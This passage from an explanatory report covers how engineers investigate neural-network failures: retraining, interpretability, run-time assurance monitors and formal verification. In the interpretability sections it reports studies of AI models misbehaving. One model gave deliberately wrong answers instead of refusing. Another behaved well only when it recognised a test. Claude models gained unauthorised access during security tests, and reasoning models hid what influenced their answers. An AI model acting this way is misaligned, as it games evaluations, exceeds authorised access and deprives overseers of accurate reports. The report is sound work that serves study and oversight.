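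A net reduction of 1,100 errors could also mean that retraining fixed 1,600 errors and introduced 500 new ones. HUDD partly addresses this by keeping the original training data, but that does not guarantee that the network will still handle correctly what it handled correctly before. When Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE, they retrained each network on all its real training images, 5% of its simulated ones and a few hundred new ones. New images that matched SEDE's rules raised accuracy on real test images by 6.1, 4.5 and 18.7 points. Images chosen by HUDD improved one network by 9.6 points but made the other two worse, by 0.1 and 5.9 points. Random images made the same two worse by 2.7 and 7.3 points.

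Fahmy and colleagues attribute the losses to a simple simulator whose unrealistic images rarely contained the conditions that caused failures. Engineers could therefore have grouped the failures sensibly and still installed a worse network. Comparing the old and new networks image by image would reveal any new errors, at least in situations the test set covers.

### Rare failures

Grouping requires several failures of the same kind, and the rarest failures may be the most dangerous. Attaoui and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by varying how often each planted cause appeared. Their recommended method covered every cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failing images, but only 85% of the less common ones. None of the methods did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. Software that looks for dense clusters may classify a few scattered images as noise, or group them with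 images that failed for a different reason.

After a crash, investigators may have only one failure to study, such as a detector missing a pedestrian whose head was hidden by an umbrella on a wet street at dusk. They could search recordings from other cars for similar scenes, run the detector on them and group any further misses, but they would have to decide what counts as similar. If they search for umbrellas, they have already assumed the cause. If they search for scenes that look alike overall, they may collect hundreds of wet streets at dusk and no other person whose head is hidden.

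## The view that requiring explanations will produce interpretability

After a single crash, investigators may have no similar failures to group it with, but they can rerun the network on the recorded images and examine what happened inside it. How much they would learn depends on interpretability research, which has no standard method for finding an internal cause. Supporters of a strict requirement think regulators should impose it before such a method exists, because companies will fund the research only once they need it to sell a network.

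### The argument from demand

"Explainability First!", a short contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) by Markus Borg, first author of *Safely Entering the Deep*, describes what safety assessors need. Assessors expect to trace each safety requirement to code and tests, and Borg asks what happens when the trace ends in a deep neural network. Engineers could continue the trace to the code that calls the network, its architecture, its weights or particular training examples. Borg suspects that assessors will want several of these, since safety evidence "tends to aim at exhaustiveness". He concludes that engineers must find ways to explain why such systems are safe before anyone can certify them.

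*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, adds a commercial motive. Amodei writes that firms keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, he calls opacity "literally a legal blocker". Anthropic therefore planned to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations, and Amodei told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it too.

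A legal requirement would strengthen this motive. Without one, a carmaker that spends years learning to explain its pedestrian detector has to compete with another that sells an equally accurate but unexplained one. If the law required explanations, the first firm to produce an acceptable one would have the market to itself until the others caught up. As a precedent, a 1970 US law required carmakers to cut some exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, before they had a proven way to do it. The government later postponed the full standard, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

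However, explanations cannot be checked as simply as an inspector can measure exhaust emissions, so a firm facing a deadline could submit one that is convincing and wrong. Amodei opposed mandates in 2025 for a related reason, arguing that the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would have had to obey any mandate, but it also stood to sell more if explanations became compulsory, so it is unclear whether a mandate would have served its commercial interest.

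Demand from certification is also older than either essay. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed replacing the link between requirements and code with a link between each unit in a network and the conditions that activate it. They worked on a network that suggests how a car should move on a highway, given 84 inputs such as the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles. They knew what certification needed, but found that existing techniques could only partly make the network understandable.

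### Why a picture is weak evidence

Saliency maps are among the methods EASA lists. The simplest kind calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

saliency of pixel i = | ∂(score) / ∂xᵢ |

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If raising xᵢ by 0.01 would move the detector's score from 0.300 to 0.302, the pixel's saliency is 0.2. The map shows pixels with high saliency in bright colours.

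Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explains what the network learned should change completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp pictures, gave almost the same picture after much of the network had become random, because it was mostly tracing edges in the image.

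An investigator who used such a method on the umbrella crash might see a crisp outline of the man and his umbrella and conclude that the umbrella had confused the detector, even though an untrained detector would have produced much the same outline. Passing the checks is only a minimum, since it shows that a map depends on the weights but not that the highlighted region caused the error.

### Changing a value inside the network

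Investigators can get better evidence by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect. In *activation patching*, they record the network's internal values as it processes one input, then copy some of those values into the network as it processes another.

Suppose they render the same street with and without the umbrella. The man scores 0.8 without it and 0.3 with it. They then rerun the umbrella picture, but give one group of units the values it had in the other run and let the later layers recalculate. If the score rises to 0.7, this group accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 difference, or 80%. If the score stays at 0.3, they try another group. They can also copy values from the umbrella run into the run without it and see whether the man's score falls. This resembles NASA's basic test for a cause.

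The group of units has to be small for the result to be informative, because copying an entire layer would usually restore the score completely and explain almost nothing. The patched run may also combine values that never occur together in real images, and other units may compensate for a change, which would hide the group's importance.

A firm that attributes an accident to a feature inside the network should meet two conditions. Changing that feature should prevent the failure in new cases, such as other people whose heads are hidden, and not just in the pictures the engineers used to find the feature. The change should also leave the network's other behaviour intact. Lowering the braking threshold would fail the second condition because it would cause more false alarms.

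### Finding a feature to change

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found units in image networks that responded to recognisable things. Amodei describes one that detected cars by combining signs of wheels below with other visual signals. Most units in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of concepts, so investigators can't simply look up the unit for heads. The mixture arises because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units, which researchers call *superposition*.

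A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the combinations. Training adjusts it to minimise

loss = ‖a − (Df + b)‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where a is the list of values at one layer of the original network, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths, none of them negative. Each column of D is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, and b is a fixed offset. The first term penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the original values badly. The second penalises it for using many features, or strong ones, at once, and λ sets the balance. If λ is too small, the features remain mixtures. If it is too large, the autoencoder discards detail that the original network was using.

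Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. People could name many of them, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. An investigator could therefore find a feature for umbrellas and miss one for half-hidden heads that mattered more. Because the method's training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features, engineers have to test separately which features cause which outputs.

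Testing every feature would take too long. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an autoencoder with two million features. To measure one feature's effect on an output exactly, they would reset it to its average value, rerun the model and see how much less likely the output became. They use an approximation instead, which needs no separate run for each feature:

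effect of feature i ≈ −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and ā is the average activity over many inputs. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss on the output changes with the activity, and a lower loss means a more likely output. Suppose the feature is 3 above its average and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the feature increases. The effect is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the output a little over half as likely as before.

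This formula suits accident investigation because it assigns zero effect to a feature that could have produced the output but stayed at its average value during the accident. But the approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between a feature's actual value and its average, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing use it to choose candidates and then change those candidates directly.

An *attribution graph* extends the idea to chains of features. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of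 the prompts they tried. A method that explains one failure in four would help an investigator, but a regulator could hardly require every firm to succeed with it.

### Faults that developers have traced

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of OpenAI, studied two faults. In one, training a language model on inaccurate health information had caused it to behave badly on many other subjects. In the other, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 for the first fault and 148 for the second. They ranked features by how much more each contributed to the bad answers than to the good ones, then strengthened or suppressed the top 100 and had another model grade new answers.

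The same feature ranked first for both faults. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it "provocative". Strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model increased the first kind of bad behaviour by 53% and the second by 40%. Investigators examining the training data could easily have treated the faults as unrelated, so identifying the internal cause added information. Suppressing some of the highest-ranked features also reduced the faults. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no test of whether the models remained as good at everything else, so their work meets only part of the standard for accident investigation.

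Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a narrower fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work they present as preliminary in *Circuits Updates*. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1%). The model was giving wrong answers instead of openly refusing.

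They looked for the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier part of a text affects the next word. Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Features for harm in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 questions. This is a specific cause with a large measured effect. Before using the change as a repair, engineers would need to test it on other questions and check that the model still refused requests it should refuse.

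Interpretability has also exposed a misleading test result in a commercial model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted the internal signal for recognising a test, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. A carmaker would face a similar problem if a detector passed its track tests because it recognised the track. The subtraction showed that the original result was unreliable, but it did not repair the model.

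Such tools can also help when investigators do not know the fault in advance. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some used interpretability productively. Before OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT, expert testers had noticed that something felt "off". Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* suggests that better tools might have helped OpenAI trace the flattery before release. This suggestion is hypothetical, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

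Real incidents have since given developers more reason to look inside their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Correcting this process cause would have prevented all four incidents, but identifying it does not establish whether the models were treating their targets as simulated, which would matter if a similar mistake occurred again.

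In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. This removes the opportunity for harm but does not explain why the model took such actions in nine runs and not in the other 34.

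All these cases involve language models. Engineers can in principle use the same methods on a pedestrian detector, and they can also easily render new test scenes for it. But success with a language model's answers to written questions is only indirect evidence that engineers could explain why a detector gave a particular wet pedestrian a low score.

### Systems that state their own reasons

Another approach is to have the system produce an explanation as it acts. In September, Daws (2026) reported in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* that researchers from the driverless car company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a system that lets cars explain their decisions in real time. A record of such explanations would be convenient for a firm answering a letter like NHTSA's to Waymo.

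Whether the record names a cause depends on how the system produces the record. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues distinguish explanations based on what controlled the car from rationalisations, which only have to fit what a viewer can see. They tried to produce the first kind by training the text generator to use the same image regions as the driving controller. But two components can use the same region for different reasons. For example, the controller might slow the car because the road is wet, while the text cites a pedestrian standing on it.

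Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the scene. If the stated reason for a car slowing was a pedestrian, they remove the pedestrian in simulation and replay the approach. If the car still slows in the same way, the pedestrian was not necessary. They should also change things missing from the explanation, such as the wet road, to see whether one of them had more effect. A firm could do this for thousands of recorded decisions and report how often the stated reason passed.

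In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that language models write before answering mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect on the answer.

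Those models are now old, and the problem may be growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), stated that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

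The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested such omissions only under explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

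A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can also make a complicated mistake that leaves no trace in the text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that models better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

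Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A rule based on this principle could require developers to show, for each new model, that its written reasoning still affects its answers. This would be more precise than requiring "an explanation", and the tests already exist. The rule would not apply to the detector in the umbrella crash, which produces scores and no text.

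### What the research teams have stopped trying to do

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to give a full account of how a model works by dividing it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Full accounts proved difficult, and in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier.

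*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one of the obstacles. Even if researchers had a perfect list of features, those features would share a limited number of internal dimensions. Two features that never occur together in real text can therefore appear strongly connected, which suggests a function that does not exist. The paper studies this problem in a single-layer model. An engineer trying to trace an aviation requirement through the weights of a large network would have to separate a great many misleading connections from the real ones.

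Some researchers still think single units can be interpreted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that units in language models are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. If this holds for large networks and for vision, the link between units and conditions that Cheng and colleagues wanted in 2017 may become practical. Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI was interested without a safety regulator requiring it.

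Lindsey considers translating a model's internal activity into text more tractable. One tool of this kind, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts a model represents at its middle layers. For the question about Dallas, it might list "Texas" before the model produces "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the text positions used to build the lens added a lot of noise. When they grouped similar activity and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings, the lens identified intermediate steps more reliably. Anthropic already uses translation tools as the basis of monitors on its working systems, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

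An investigator needs less from these translations than a monitor does, because a monitor has to be right at the time. An investigator can treat a translation as a hypothesis and spend weeks testing it. If one suggested that the detector had found legs but no head, engineers could restore the value for the head and see whether the score rose. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan from Oxford, proposes having an AI agent do much of this work, from locating the responsible features to choosing an edit. It notes that editing methods have different side effects, so the agent would also have to check what else each edit changed.

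The change of priorities gives the argument from demand some support. Lindsey lists a growing need for "root-cause analysis" of AI incidents as one reason for the change, so practical demand affected what the researchers worked on. But the demand came mostly from developers' own incidents and safety concerns, and it moved effort away from complete accounts. Amodei had set a goal for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and had bet on a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Lindsey's assessment makes the 2027 goal look doubtful, but provides little evidence about the longer-term one.

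A regulator that demanded a complete account of a network today would be asking for something that two leading teams have moved away from. It could more reasonably ask for the internal cause of a particular failure, with evidence from a change inside the network. The regulator could check that evidence without understanding the network, by running the detector before and after the change on scenes the firm had never seen, some with people whose heads are hidden and others with ordinary traffic. Counts of the people the detector still missed and the new mistakes it made would be closer to an exhaust measurement than any written explanation could be.

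## The view that neural networks should be confined within verified limits

Supporters of hybrid designs would let a neural network drive or fly, but only within limits that simpler, verified components enforce. If a detector missed a pedestrian but another component stopped the car in time, a regulator would have less need to know why the detector failed.

Their case is strongest when the guarantee does not depend on the network. If engineers prove that a car will stop before it reaches an obstacle, whatever its network commands, the proof covers failures that nobody has seen yet, including ones whose causes nobody would have guessed. It remains valid after developers retrain the network because it does not rely on the weights. Like the vibration alarm on the nuclear plant's cooling pump, the limit prevents the harm from recurring even if the network makes the same mistake again.

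The trusted components can be ordinary software, so engineers can link the code to requirements, measure test coverage and find a faulty line after an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that verifying these components gets no harder as the network grows more complex.

### How run-time assurance works

*Run-time assurance* means checking a system's commands while it operates and replacing the unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted part was a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.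 The system worked without identifying why the pilot had stopped flying properly, so it could have rescued the jet from a neural network's mistake in the same way.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It works in four steps:

1. The network, or any other untrusted controller, proposes a command, such as keeping to 50 km/h.
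2. A runtime monitor works out where that command would take the system.
3. A switching rule determines whether a verified fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could not, the fallback takes over at once, for example by braking.

The switching rule therefore depends on what the fallback can do. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that engineers identify the states from which the fallback can always recover, and the system switches at the edge of that region. Waiting until something goes wrong can be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid the wall.

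In the umbrella crash, the car needed 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h on the wet road. If a monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels another 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor can accept the network's command only while the nearest obstacle is at least 25.4 metres away. If the obstacle is 26 metres away, the monitor can still accept the command. At the next check the distance is 24.6 metres, so the fallback has to brake, and the car stops with 60 centimetres to spare. The proof holds only if its assumptions about brakes and tyres are true. If there is ice on the road and the car needs 40 metres to stop, the fallback starts too late.

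ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods, uses the same arrangement and also calls for checks on the data that the monitor receives. Engineers still have to work out the switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. They also have to keep the trusted parts running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. It no longer protects the system if an operating system crash stops the monitor or the fallback.

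### A distance rule for cars

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety in 2017. One rule gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a for its response time ρ and then brakes at only b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time, and the other two are the braking distances of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

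Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. With a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, they must stay about 40 metres apart. If the rear car's assured braking falls to 3 m/s² because the road is wet, the distance rises to 59 metres.

A network could plan the car's route and lane changes by any method, while the monitor made the car brake whenever the gap shrank to d. After a crash, an investigator could calculate from the log whether the car had followed the rule. But someone has to choose the four constants, and cautious values produce gaps so large that other drivers keep pulling into them. The rule is also meant only to keep the car from causing a crash, so it cannot stop a lorry from hitting the car from behind.

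### Proving a limit on the network itself

Sometimes the network's own output has to stay within limits, and engineers can try to prove that it does. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the task as showing that every input meeting one condition produces an output meeting another. A verification tool may return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The tool is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite and correct answer.

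Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two units, A and B, and adds up their values:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Unit A computes the first term and unit B computes the second. Suppose the engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

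The quickest method tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the two units can't both output 1 for the same input. A reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and B only when x₂ is 1.

A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For a number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + ½, so the upper bound on y is 1.5, which is closer but still not enough.

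The exact answer comes from splitting the problem according to which units are active, meaning that their input is positive:

| Unit A | Unit B | y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

The engineers have therefore proved that y is at most 1 for every input in the range. Tests could not check every input, because there are infinitely many.

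Two units give four cases, and n units can give 2ⁿ. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. Good tools avoid checking most of them by splitting only where the quick bounds fail. In the example, once A is inactive, the simplest bound shows that y is at most 1, so the tool doesn't need to split on B.

No known method avoids the problem in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard logic puzzle about whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, into a question about a network. A fast method for every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. It is also not known whether verification needs exponential time in the worst case. The usual reason for thinking so was the Exponential Time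 Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT does, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and developers worried that certified aircraft hardware lacked the memory for it. They trained 45 networks as a possible replacement, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

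Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, which solves systems of linear inequalities and is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It searches for an input that violates a property. During the search, it lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them. It splits the search into cases only when it has repaired the same unit several times. When it reached an answer, the deepest chain of splits involved 21 to 69 of the 300 units on average, depending on the property.

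Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The work was slow, with one property taking 50 hours to prove for a single network.

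One counterexample exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The other 35 all concerned the same property, which said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting instead. A complete set of proofs would show only that the networks give the intended advice. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following that advice keeps aircraft apart.

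Verification can also find problems that checking the training data cannot. Cheng and colleagues first confirmed that the data for their highway network contained no examples of a dangerous manoeuvre, moving quickly to the left when another vehicle was there. They trained several networks of different sizes on that data and calculated the highest leftward speed each could suggest in that situation. The networks were not equally safe despite the clean data, with a maximum of 0.47 metres per second for one and 2.11 for another. For the largest, with 240 units, the search for the exact maximum ran out of time, but they could prove in about three hours that its suggested speed never exceeded 3 metres per second. Engineers may therefore be able to prove a looser limit when finding the exact maximum takes too long.

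### How far the tools have come

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between verification tools. The contest includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds per question.

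In the main part of the contest, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%). The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Weights per network | Questions | Answered by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
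| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but answered far fewer of the questions about small vision transformers, whose attention mechanism is harder to bound than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that task is not a good test of whether a tool's proofs are right, because its designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

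Verification tools have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a network may violate a limit by a tiny amount even though the proof is correct. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A certification authority would then not have to trust the tool that found the proof.

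Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It answered 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. AI has evidently made good verification tools much easier to write. Verifying monitors and fallbacks is a different job, and Vibecheck is not evidence that AI-written, machine-checked proofs have made it easier. They plausibly could, since a braking monitor may be only a few pages of code. But the proofs would still rest on assumptions about tyres, brakes and sensors, which engineers would have to test on real vehicles.

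### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Engineers can state a property for ACAS Xu because its inputs are meaningful quantities such as angles and distances, so they can define "another aircraft directly ahead" as a range of those values. To state the corresponding property for a pedestrian detector, they would need a formula that picks out every possible array of pixels that shows a pedestrian, and they could use that formula in place of the network.

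Researchers usually prove a narrower property called *local robustness*, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given, correctly classified picture alters the network's result. Such proofs are useful because networks can be surprisingly fragile. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show that turning a single pixel green in a dashboard camera picture made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

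One task in the 2026 contest resembles the pedestrian problem. Tools must prove that a simplified object detector, which works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, still finds the same object after any small change to the image. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases. An equivalent proof for the car in the umbrella crash might show that if the detector clearly detects a man, it still detects him when the image is slightly noisy. The proof would not cover the same man under an umbrella, because the umbrella completely changes a large part of the image.

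The ranges are often tiny. Another task is to check whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves, but the movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Training a network to be easier to verify widens the range but makes the network less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, ordinary networks are right well over 90% of the time. One network trained this way was right 83.5% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both right and robust for 66% of the photographs. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large was right 57% of the time, with proofs for 35%.

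A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the pictures the proof must cover. In one of the contest's tasks, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and four more numbers vary the scene. The tool has to prove that a network estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a given range. The winner solved 20 of 21 such problems. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants, because the range covers distances and scenes instead of pixels. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, so if the generator's training data had no umbrellas, the proof would have the same gap as the detector.

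### Monitors that share the network's mistakes

Engineers can avoid having to define a pedestrian by limiting the car's movement instead. Mobileye's rule, for example, refers only to speeds and distances. But if the monitor gets those numbers from the detector that gave the man under the umbrella a score of 0.3, its input will describe an empty road, and it will correctly apply the rule and not brake. The car would then hit him even if every line of the monitor's code had been verified.

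The monitor therefore needs its own way of detecting obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design called Perception Simplex, which uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm groups the measured points into objects. Earlier work proved that it always detects an object at distance x if the object's height y is large enough:

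y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. To be certain of detection, an object must be at least 10 centimetres tall, plus one centimetre for every metre of distance. A man 1.8 metres tall is therefore certain to be detected up to 170 metres away, with or without an umbrella. The algorithm only has to establish that something is there, so it does not need to recognise him as a pedestrian.

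A person lying in the road might be only 30 centimetres high, and by the same formula the algorithm is certain to detect them only within 20 metres. The car would have to drive at no more than about 44 km/h to be sure of stopping in time on the wet road. The firm would have to either lower the speed or exclude people lying down from the guarantee.

Perception Simplex also covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. A car may need to treat a child on the pavement differently from a bin of the same height, because the child might run into the road, and it still depends on a network to tell them apart. The school bus incidents that NHTSA asked Waymo about are a similar case. A monitor that prevents collisions would not have stopped the car from passing a bus with its stop arm out, since the car did not hit anything. A monitor for that rule would have to recognise the stop arm, probably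 with another network.

### Fallbacks that are unsafe or too cautious

Perception Simplex can override the networks only by bringing the car to a full stop. This is usually safe on a city street, but it could cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. If a monitor often stops the car needlessly, the owner may be tempted to loosen the limits. According to Bansal and colleagues, Perception Simplex can make a car perform much worse even when its networks have made no mistake.

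Their own design tries to reduce unnecessary stops. When the monitor rejects a command, it reports to the driving software which limit the command would break and requests another. It stops the car, as a fallback, only if the new command is also unsafe. The safety proof is short. The car carries out the original or revised command only if the monitor has approved it, and otherwise uses the fallback, which is assumed to be safe.

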